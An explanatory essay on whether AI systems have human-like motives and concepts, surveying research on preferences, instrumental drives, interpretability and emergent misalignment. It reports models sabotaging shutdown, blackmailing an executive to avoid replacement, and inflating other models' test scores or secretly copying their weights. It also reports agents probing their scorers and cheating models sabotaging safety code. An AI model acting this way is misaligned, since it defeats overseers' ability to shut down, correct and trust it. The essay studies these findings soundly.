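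In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping a system than as the system's goal. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have argued that a sufficiently advanced agent might tamper with the source of its reward. Their argument concerns agents that plan how to get reward, but it doesn't show that training will always produce such agents, nor does Turner's show that it never will.

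An AI system can also pick up human motives from its training text. People write about hating dull work, wanting to be liked and fearing death. A model that predicts such writing well has to capture how these motives affect what people say and do. It may then behave as if it had the motives itself, especially if they suit the persona it presents, even though it lacks the bodily needs that helped produce them in people.

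### Points or pain

Biologists can measure the strength of an animal's motives by setting them against each other. An animal might put up with an uncomfortable temperature to get better food, but only up to a point. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method for nine language models. Each model had to choose 1, 2 or 3, received that number of points and was told to get as many points as possible. In one version, the models were told that choosing 3 would also cause a brief pain. In another, they were told that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers varied the intensity of both and ran each prompt 50 times. With neither in the prompt, every model chose 3 every time.

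Four of the models made at least one clear trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched to another number when it was more intense. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Claude 3 Opus usually refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense" but rarely refused when it was "excruciating", which suggests that it didn't rank the words as people would.

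The game delivered no pain, and the models had no bodily state for pain to disturb. Keeling and colleagues suggest that the models may represent how strongly pain motivates people, and use this to imitate human choices without being motivated themselves. Safety training could explain why some models avoided all pain. Seven of the nine avoided pain more than they sought pleasure, which might reflect Western attitudes in the training text. The researchers leave open the possibility that such representations do motivate the models, and they don't treat the game as a test of whether models can feel. The same behaviour is better evidence of a motive in an animal, because animals don't learn to avoid heat from written descriptions of people avoiding it.

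### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Random answers would break this rule for a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models broke it less than 1 per cent of the time.

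The researchers could also assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that models usually chose the outcome with the higher number. This worked better for larger models. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that consistent choices from a fixed list don't show that a model has coherent values. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A statement about protecting a forest, for instance, might range from a vague promise to a ban with strict enforcement. They had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

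| | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering improved every model's results, but the largest model did worse than the middle-sized one. The test is strict because one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. A model whose rates of choosing the seven versions fell in a random order, with no ties, would pass only once in 5,040 comparisons. But a model that always rejected all seven would pass without distinguishing between them. The results suggest these models have real but patchy preferences.

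Even a consistent preference might not make a model try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and could then predict about 94 per cent of their other choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged a model to do well, judges preferred its text 76.8 per cent of the time.

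The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, or they may have been doing their ordinary best in both cases. But they did respond when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful. Their work then won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for a competition that had no stated outcome. A person can also prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it, so this experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that the models' preferences act as incentives than against the idea that they have preferences.

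In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. When offered a short or a long version of a task, such as sorting 10 or 20 words alphabetically, the models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that required a similar amount of writing. This difference was larger in more capable models. When choosing between questions, the models tended to avoid those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. When choosing between professional tasks, they generally preferred scientific and technical work to real estate.

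Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't obviously explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Sorting words doesn't tire a model, so its dislike of tedium might come from imitating people, who often complain about dull tasks. The tendency to avoid unwelcome truths is easier to trace to post-training, in which people may give low scores to answers they dislike.

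Of the types of question, the models most preferred what the researchers call "leisure" questions, which invited the kind of text models produce when they can write about anything. This preference might show enjoyment, or it might show only that a model tends to choose what it is already likely to write.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. For example, if a programmer reversed the scores a chess program gives to positions, the program would use the same skill to try to lose. If the thesis is right, we can't rely on disturbing preferences like GPT-4o's to disappear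 as models become more intelligent.

Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could be excellent at finding means to its ends and still lack whatever it needs to grasp moral truths. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2022, arguing that warnings about superintelligence rely on two ideas of intelligence. The system has to be intelligent enough to outwit humanity in every field, yet it never uses that intelligence to question its own goal.

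That would be odd in a person, but a system could question its goal and still keep it. It has to judge the goal by some standard, and if its only standard is how many paperclips exist, the goal of making paperclips will pass. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against systems that, like people, have several conflicting goals, because one goal can then give them a reason to revise another.

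Bostrom's thesis is about which goals are possible, so it is little help in predicting which goals training will produce. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text. This is compatible with the thesis, since different training could have produced different preferences. The growing similarity also isn't evidence that the models were converging on good goals. For example, they became less willing to have their values changed as they grew, though Mazeika and colleagues found no sign that they actively resisted this.

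### Reasons to stay switched on

Computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals from changing, because doing so would help them achieve those goals. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to protect itself because it can't fetch the coffee if it stops working.

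These "drives" differ from thirst. An animal drinks without having to know that it would otherwise die, whereas Omohundro's system stays on because it has worked out that being on helps it achieve some other goal. Once it has achieved that goal, it may have no further reason to stay on.

The argument that an AI system would try to stay on applies to many goals because staying on can leave more outcomes within reach. Suppose a system can reach outcomes A, B and C only if it stays on, and outcome D only by shutting down. If it is equally likely to rank the four in any order, the chance that its favourite requires staying on is three in four. If 99 outcomes require staying on and one requires shutting down, the chance is 99 per cent. But developers don't pick goals at random, and the result depends on how someone divides up the outcomes.

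In 2024 the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined what would follow if a system's desires were random. He found a tendency to keep options open, which often favours staying switched on, and a tendency to preserve existing desires, but no general tendency towards some of the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun had objected in 2019 that AI systems never had to evolve and so have no survival instinct. That is a good reason not to expect a machine to fear death, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require an instinct.

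Tests from 2025 give his argument some support. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted it as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem. Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time. It complied 84 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to allow a shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when they told it that this took priority over the maths. It still complied every time when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the original instructions, it always complied if the shutdown came after it had finished the problems.

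Gemini accepted shutdown once its work was done, which fits Omohundro's argument better than a survival instinct, since an animal that has just eaten will still run from a predator. Judging by some of its written reasoning, Gemini may also have taken the warning for part of the puzzle. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Some researchers find it reassuring that instructions make so much difference. Others reply that developers can't write an instruction against every unwanted shortcut, and that an ordinary task is enough to give a system a reason to resist.

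The results of a 2025 Anthropic experiment are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. Models handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Most models blackmailed him in at least some runs, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario. The models might also have been following a familiar story in which a threatened character uses a secret to save itself.

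Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes more recent findings that models protect other models from shutdown, for example by inflating their test scores or secretly copying their weights. They often do this without any explicit incentive. Omohundro's argument doesn't readily explain this, because keeping another model running may not help with the task at hand. Imitation of humans might explain it, since people often protect their colleagues. Yang's paper offers a way to classify such behaviour but doesn't settle what causes it.

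### Studying the scorer

AI agents in a real security incident seemed to act mainly to understand how their scoring worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, is a partial animal counterpart. He learned to read the faces of the people judging his answers, but he could do this without any idea that they were judging him. Animals also seek information that has no practical use. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported that monkeys preferred to find out in advance whether they would get a large or small drink of water, although knowing did not change the amount.

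Animals can't easily investigate what makes something rewarding. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward depends on a calculation in the animal's own brain, which the animal can't inspect. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats bypass this calculation by connecting a lever to electrodes in their brains. The rats pressed the lever repeatedly for the stimulation, but they still couldn't study how it worked. The program that scores an AI agent is usually separate from the agent, which may be able to find, read and test it.

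Students trying to work out what an examiner wants are a closer comparison. Language models have learned from a lot of writing by people who have taken exams, so the agents' interest in scoring may come partly from us. But a student usually wants a good mark in order to get something else, such as a job or a parent's approval, and Hans wanted food. It is unclear whether the agents wanted anything beyond the score, or even wanted the score itself. They may have just treated it as the definition of their task.

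## Do AI systems use concepts that humans lack?

When we say that an AI agent is interested in its score, we assume that something inside it corresponds to our concept of a score. The agent might instead sort situations by a distinction that people don't make. People might lack a concept because nobody has thought of it yet or because nobody could ever learn it, so finding a new concept inside a machine wouldn't show that people can't learn it.

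### Finding a concept inside a network

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to lie close together, and some differences in meaning correspond to directions. For example, in an early word model, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen".

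Researchers can find a direction for refusal by recording a model's activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. They then have to check whether the model uses this direction. Pierucci and colleagues describe a study in which removing a refusal direction made a model refuse much less, and adding it made the model refuse more. They also cite experiments in which internal patterns matched recognisable features of a text but had little effect on what the model did with it.

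Concepts can also have other shapes. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and use the circle to work out which day comes a few days after another.

Most of these methods need a human concept to start from, because someone has to sort the examples into refusals and acceptances. Other methods break the activity into recurring patterns without using labels, but researchers then usually judge the patterns by whether they can name them. Networks have room for an enormous variety of representations, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens in such a large universe, and suggest that researchers find familiar representations because they mostly look for them. That may be right, but researchers would get the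 same results if models contained few unfamiliar representations.

### Adding by turning dials

Some small networks have learned a method of addition that hardly anyone would think of using. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) explains in full how the method works for clock arithmetic.

Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A person might add 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtract 12. The network treats the numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

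The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) lists the steps by which it combines them, which rely on two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosines of 270 and 150 degrees are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The rules therefore give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

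The network then scores each possible answer by how closely its angle matches the result. If it used only one dial, 2 o'clock would score 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock would each score 0.87. The problem is worse on a larger clock. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Nanda and colleagues used 113 numbers, so with one dial the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.99. The network gets around this by using several dials that turn at different speeds. On the 12-hour clock, a second dial could turn 150 degrees for each hour:

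| Hours from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the 30-degree dial | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score from the 150-degree dial | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now scores twice as much as the next-highest answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports three to eight speeds in Nanda and colleagues' networks.

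This method is alien, but its concepts aren't, since people have understood angles and rotation for thousands of years.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that a network multiplying on the same kind of clock turns multiplication into addition by using exponents, as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, 3² is 9, which is the same as 2, and 3³ is 27, which is the same as 6. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which is the same as 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also the same as 5. Researchers had suspected a less intelligible method because the network's activity seemed to involve every possible speed at once. It looked that way because they had analysed it with a mathematical tool suited to addition, and a tool suited to multiplication revealed a simple pattern.

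Other networks have learned similar methods. An image generator trained to do addition in images also used repeating patterns and the rules of trigonometry, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026). But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for the same sums, and it proposes a more abstract description that covers them all. Whether two networks use "the same" method therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

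### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, as models become more capable, they move towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should represent that world in similar ways.

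Huh and colleagues tested this with captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the picture's own caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Better language models had more matches with vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that score is high.

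Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks larger can by itself raise the similarity scores between them. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores from shuffled data, in which items no longer matched. Measures of overall similarity then showed little convergence. The models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how close those items were. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

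Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange standards of agreement in a single mathematical structure. The Platonic claim is at the top, but the evidence for it, overlap between neighbours, is near the bottom. The evidence therefore supports some convergence, but much less than the Platonic claim requires.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more general argument for convergence, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The movements of individual molecules in a container of gas are almost useless for predicting what will happen across the room. For that you need only a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to learn the same summaries, because little other information is useful at a distance. This resembles Minsky's expectation that aliens would think in terms of objects and causes. But which summaries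 are useful also depends on what a system can sense and what it has to predict. Von Uexküll's tick, for example, needs to recognise butyric acid but has little need to distinguish deer from dogs.

Agreement among AI systems also doesn't show that they agree with us. Image-recognition networks make mistakes more like one another's than like ours, so they may share distinctions that people don't make. Agreement between language models and people is poor evidence that they arrived at the same concepts independently, since the models learn from what people write.

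AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, provides better evidence. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately identify many human chess concepts from its internal activity. Its knowledge of openings developed rapidly around the time these concepts appeared. AlphaZero and human players arrived at many of the same ideas independently, but they were playing the same game with a small set of rules, and two minds that learn about the world in different ways have much more room to differ.

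### Concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. A mermaid wouldn't count, because people can easily combine the ideas of a woman and a fish. Nor would a distinction count just because a language lacks words for it. English doesn't have separate basic words for light and dark blue, as Russian does, but English speakers can understand the difference.

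Pierucci and colleagues imagine that stranger concepts might lie along a path from a model's representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. People have no concept halfway between the two, but a computer can find a midpoint by averaging the lists of numbers that represent them. This means little by itself, because a computer can average any two lists. The midpoint would matter only if the model used it, for example if activity near that point changed the model's answers in a consistent way.

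Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which assumes that a network could be in infinitely many internal states. Any set of those states defines a property, which the network has when it is in a state from that set. Every description people can write is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings could go in one endless numbered list. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the sets of states can't all go in such a list, so some properties have no finite description.

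Real networks have only finitely many states, but a version of the argument still applies. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and therefore 2<sup>1024</sup> (about 10<sup>308</sup>) possible properties. There are only about 10<sup>143</sup> strings of up to 100 letters and spaces, so at most one property in about 10<sup>165</sup> could have a description that short.

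This doesn't show that any model uses a property that people can't describe, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. The first version of the argument applies equally to a thermometer if its reading can take infinitely many values, and nobody thinks a thermometer has alien concepts. Almost all the properties it counts are arbitrary collections of states. The distinctions a real network computes have finite descriptions, because its weights and program fit in a computer file. Such a description might be far too long to help anyone understand the distinction, but that is different from having no description. Counting possible properties, like Yudkowsky's count of possible minds, leaves out what training is likely to produce.

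How a system is trained gives a better reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. A system trained to predict tends to learn any distinction that improves its predictions, whether or not people make it. Image networks already use patterns in photographs that people don't notice. Pierucci and colleagues also point to systems that learn from electronic noses or touch sensors, which divide up the world differently from our senses. In other research, AI agents trained together on shared tasks invented codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. These systems seem more likely to develop alien concepts than a language model trained mostly on human writing, though a code can be hard to read even when it refers only to familiar things.

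### How to look for one

Pierucci and colleagues propose starting with the model's activity instead of a human concept. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that recurs in many contexts, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They would compare the results with those of equally large random changes, since almost any large disturbance affects a model. To avoid being misled by coincidences, they would find the pattern in one set of data and test it in another. They would try to interpret the pattern only after these tests. If it had stable effects but every attempt to interpret it failed or gave a different answer, it would be a candidate for a concept that humans lack.

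The paper's examples of xeno-representations are all hypothetical, and it doesn't report finding a real one. One example is a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter. It would be odd for a model to track this, but the description is easy to understand. Another is a set of internal states that the model treats as interchangeable, though nobody can find anything they have in common. Researchers could show that swapping one state for another made no difference and still not know why.

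The last step of the test is the hardest to interpret, because a failure to understand a pattern may be temporary. The network that multiplied would have looked like a good candidate for having a concept humans lack until someone analysed it with the right tool. Shanahan's white cube on the Moon raises the same difficulty. The proposed experiments could find distinctions that people don't currently have, but no number of failed attempts to interpret them could prove that people would never understand them.

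### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may contain chess knowledge that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such knowledge and teach it to grandmasters. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activity that might correspond to concepts, without choosing the concepts in advance. They kept a concept only if it seemed both new and teachable, and they tested teachability by checking whether another version of the program could learn the concept from examples.

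Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no definitions. All four did better on the new puzzles, though Schut and colleagues also discuss a concept they failed to teach.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final stage. In a 2025 summary, Schut and colleagues call it preliminary and a proof of concept. If the result holds up, it shows that people can learn a concept first identified as a direction in a neural network's activations, even if it has no name. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had discarded the concepts that another program couldn't learn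 from examples.

The grandmasters' position is a little like that of the nine-year-olds in Nagel's argument, who couldn't know what was beyond their understanding. But chess players can test an idea by playing it, so they can find out that a move is good before anyone understands why.

### What a model can put into words

A model can also use a concept that is familiar to people without putting it into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish the concepts a model is ready to put into words from those it isn't, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the model's activity makes it more likely to write that token, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to find what the model was generally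 ready to say.

When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

These directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. In another experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split its representation of each item into the part made of these directions and the rest. When they replaced the first part with that of a different item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Replacing the rest had this effect only 5 per cent of the time, even though it made up about 93 per cent of the representation.

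Most of the patterns that Gurnee and colleagues identified in the other 90 per cent or more of the model's activity concerned grammar and bookkeeping, such as keeping track of a position in the text, so it would be a mistake to treat that activity as alien thought. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place without any number appearing among the active words. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. When the researchers changed these numbers from the forties to the sixties, the answer became 65. The model had used an ordinary quantity without putting it into words until it was asked, much as people keep their balance without being able to say how.

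Named concepts seem to matter most when the model has to reason flexibly. In one test, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question or task, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity while it processed the words of that question or task. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the most active named concepts across many layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative.

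This is some evidence that Claude's flexible reasoning depends on concepts that people have words for, even when it doesn't write them down, though other concepts could also play a role in the same reasoning. The method builds every direction from a single token, so it can miss a familiar idea that takes several words to express, and it can't directly detect an idea that has no words.

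## Does it matter for safety how alien AI minds are?

People predict one another largely by assuming that other minds work like their own. If a new colleague can solve differential equations, people assume she can add. If she hands in a wallet she found, they trust her with the office keys. These guesses usually work because people are built alike and grow up among other people. Someone who makes the same guesses about an AI system may be relying on similarities that don't exist. Freire and colleagues point out that people also act on what these systems suggest.

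### What people expect of AI systems

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about what language models can do. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral judgement.

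Seeing one answer often made people too confident that a model would get another question right. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly identified which position a footballer was playing after some swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed when asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

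Vafa and colleagues used the judgements to train a program that predicts people's expectations, and compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who wants medical advice, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, though the best model scored only 0.392. All eight models are now several generations old, but GPT-4's greater ability evidently hadn't made its failures easier to foresee.

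A more capable model can be worse to use when its users can't tell where it will fail. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user soon learns to ask it nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it solve the hard problems, trusts it with all three, and gets wrong answers to the single-variable ones. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes the opposite mistake, in which people who see an AI fail at something easy tend to conclude that it can't do anything harder.

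People also misjudge what an AI will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make decisions such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what was chosen by GPT-4o, which was more generous than people in the giving games. Participants also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose what they had chosen themselves, and experience with AI didn't noticeably improve their predictions. When another 300 people predicted human choices instead, they projected their own preferences about as strongly but were much more accurate, because other people's choices were more like their own.

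The three economists also show mathematically that this mistake can make people worse off when AI improves. Suppose someone who decides without looking into the details is typically off by 1 unit, and an AI is off by 2.2. If the person thinks the AI's errors are half their real size, they expect it to be off by 1.1, so they decide for themselves. If the AI then improves until it is off by 1.8, the person expects an error of 0.9 and lets the AI decide. The decision is now typically off by 1.8 instead of 1.

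### Four views of a chatbot

Better predictions would require a better understanding of what kind of thing AI systems are. There are four competing views, and they imply very different ways of keeping these systems safe.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the most alarming view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training selects for behaviour and leaves the motives behind it largely to chance. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes this kind of worry, that an AI might acquire strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training but lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. A popular cartoon shows such an AI as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a smiling mask. Marks and colleagues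 compare the monster to an actor playing Hamlet, who could make the prince demand higher pay for actors if he wanted to. But the monster's motives, unlike a human actor's, might make no sense to us.

Marks and colleagues favour the persona selection model, on which the best guide to a chatbot's behaviour is the character it presents, the Assistant. They accept that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a novel. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If so, people's ordinary understanding of one another would still be useful, and researchers could look inside the model for patterns they already know from human writing.

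In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots as role play without a player. They used the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays honestly picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may never pick one. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then generates the answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. They suggested that a model similarly keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. On this view, no one behind the characters has a true opinion to hide. They still saw a danger, because a chatbot playing someone desperate to survive could do as much harm as a desperate person if it had the means.

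This view is close to the persona selection model, and Marks and colleagues credit Shanahan's work as one of their sources. The two views differ mainly on how fixed the Assistant's character is. If post-training makes it stable, knowing its traits should help predict what it will do in later conversations, but the conversation so far may matter more if the character still takes shape as the model responds.

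Finally, some people think that words like "lie" and "want" add little to an engineering description. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) objects to a newspaper's claim that ChatGPT can lie, arguing that such systems either produce efficient outputs or malfunction. A more careful version of this view would accept that networks contain complicated patterns, but would describe them by what activates them and what they change. On this view, engineers can explain an AI system's failures without attributing mental states to it, as they do when a bridge collapses.

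### One case, four predictions

Suppose a developer further trains a helpful chatbot on a single bad habit, writing code with security holes without telling the user. Someone then asks it an ordinary question unrelated to programming.

If an alien agent is behind the mask, the simplest prediction is that it will learn to write bad code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. Its drives might also change, but there would be no particular reason for the change to resemble human wickedness. People who hold this view make few definite predictions here because they think the agent's motives are hard to know.

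The persona selection model predicts more specifically that training the Assistant to secretly put security holes in other people's programs should make it more like a malicious person in general, because someone who does that is probably malicious. It should give nasty answers on unrelated subjects. The effect should disappear if the user asks for the faulty code, because a helpful person would supply it.

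If the model is role-playing with no player behind the roles, we should expect much the same thing, but with more variation. Training would make the model more likely to play a villain, but not certain to. If asked the same question ten times, it might answer as a villain twice and as a helpful assistant eight times.

A model uses the same weights for every task, so changing them for one task can affect others. A simple engineering view overlooks this and leads to the prediction that only the model's code will get worse. Someone who took it into account would expect the changes to spread wherever the model uses the same internal patterns, but would have to find those patterns before predicting where.

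### Bad code and bad characters

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, none of which mentioned the security holes. They asked the trained model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. It told a bored user to try expired medicines, and it said it would invite leading Nazis to dinner. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

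They also trained the model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model didn't become hostile. Developers have since turned this finding into a training method called inoculation prompting, which makes an unwanted behaviour acceptable in context so that the model won't generalise from it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

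Later studies found the effect with other kinds of training. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sport. Some gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable made it much less likely to misbehave in other ways, although it still cheated.

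Models don't always generalise towards malice. A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds later answered that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain this answer by pointing out that someone who uses those names probably lives in that period. The example supports their explanation, because a general tendency to give bad answers wouldn't explain why the model chose 38.

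OpenAI researchers also looked inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after this kind of training. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In ordinary text, the same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned about people. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the bad behavior.

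These results fit the persona selection model well, but Marks and colleagues published their account a year after Betley's experiment, so explaining the results is weaker evidence for it than predicting them would have been. The other views can also explain them. Betley's model still gave acceptable answers most of the time, which is roughly what one would expect from role play without a player, although a villain could also choose to be pleasant most of the time.

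Turner, Soligo and their colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't involve characters. They could teach a model to give bad advice about medicine alone, but only by penalising it for changing its other answers. Learning to give bad advice about everything apparently took an easier change to the weights. This explains why training on bad medical advice affects other answers, but not why those answers would include a wish to rule the world. The explanation for that has to involve something about human characters, or about the texts in which they appear.

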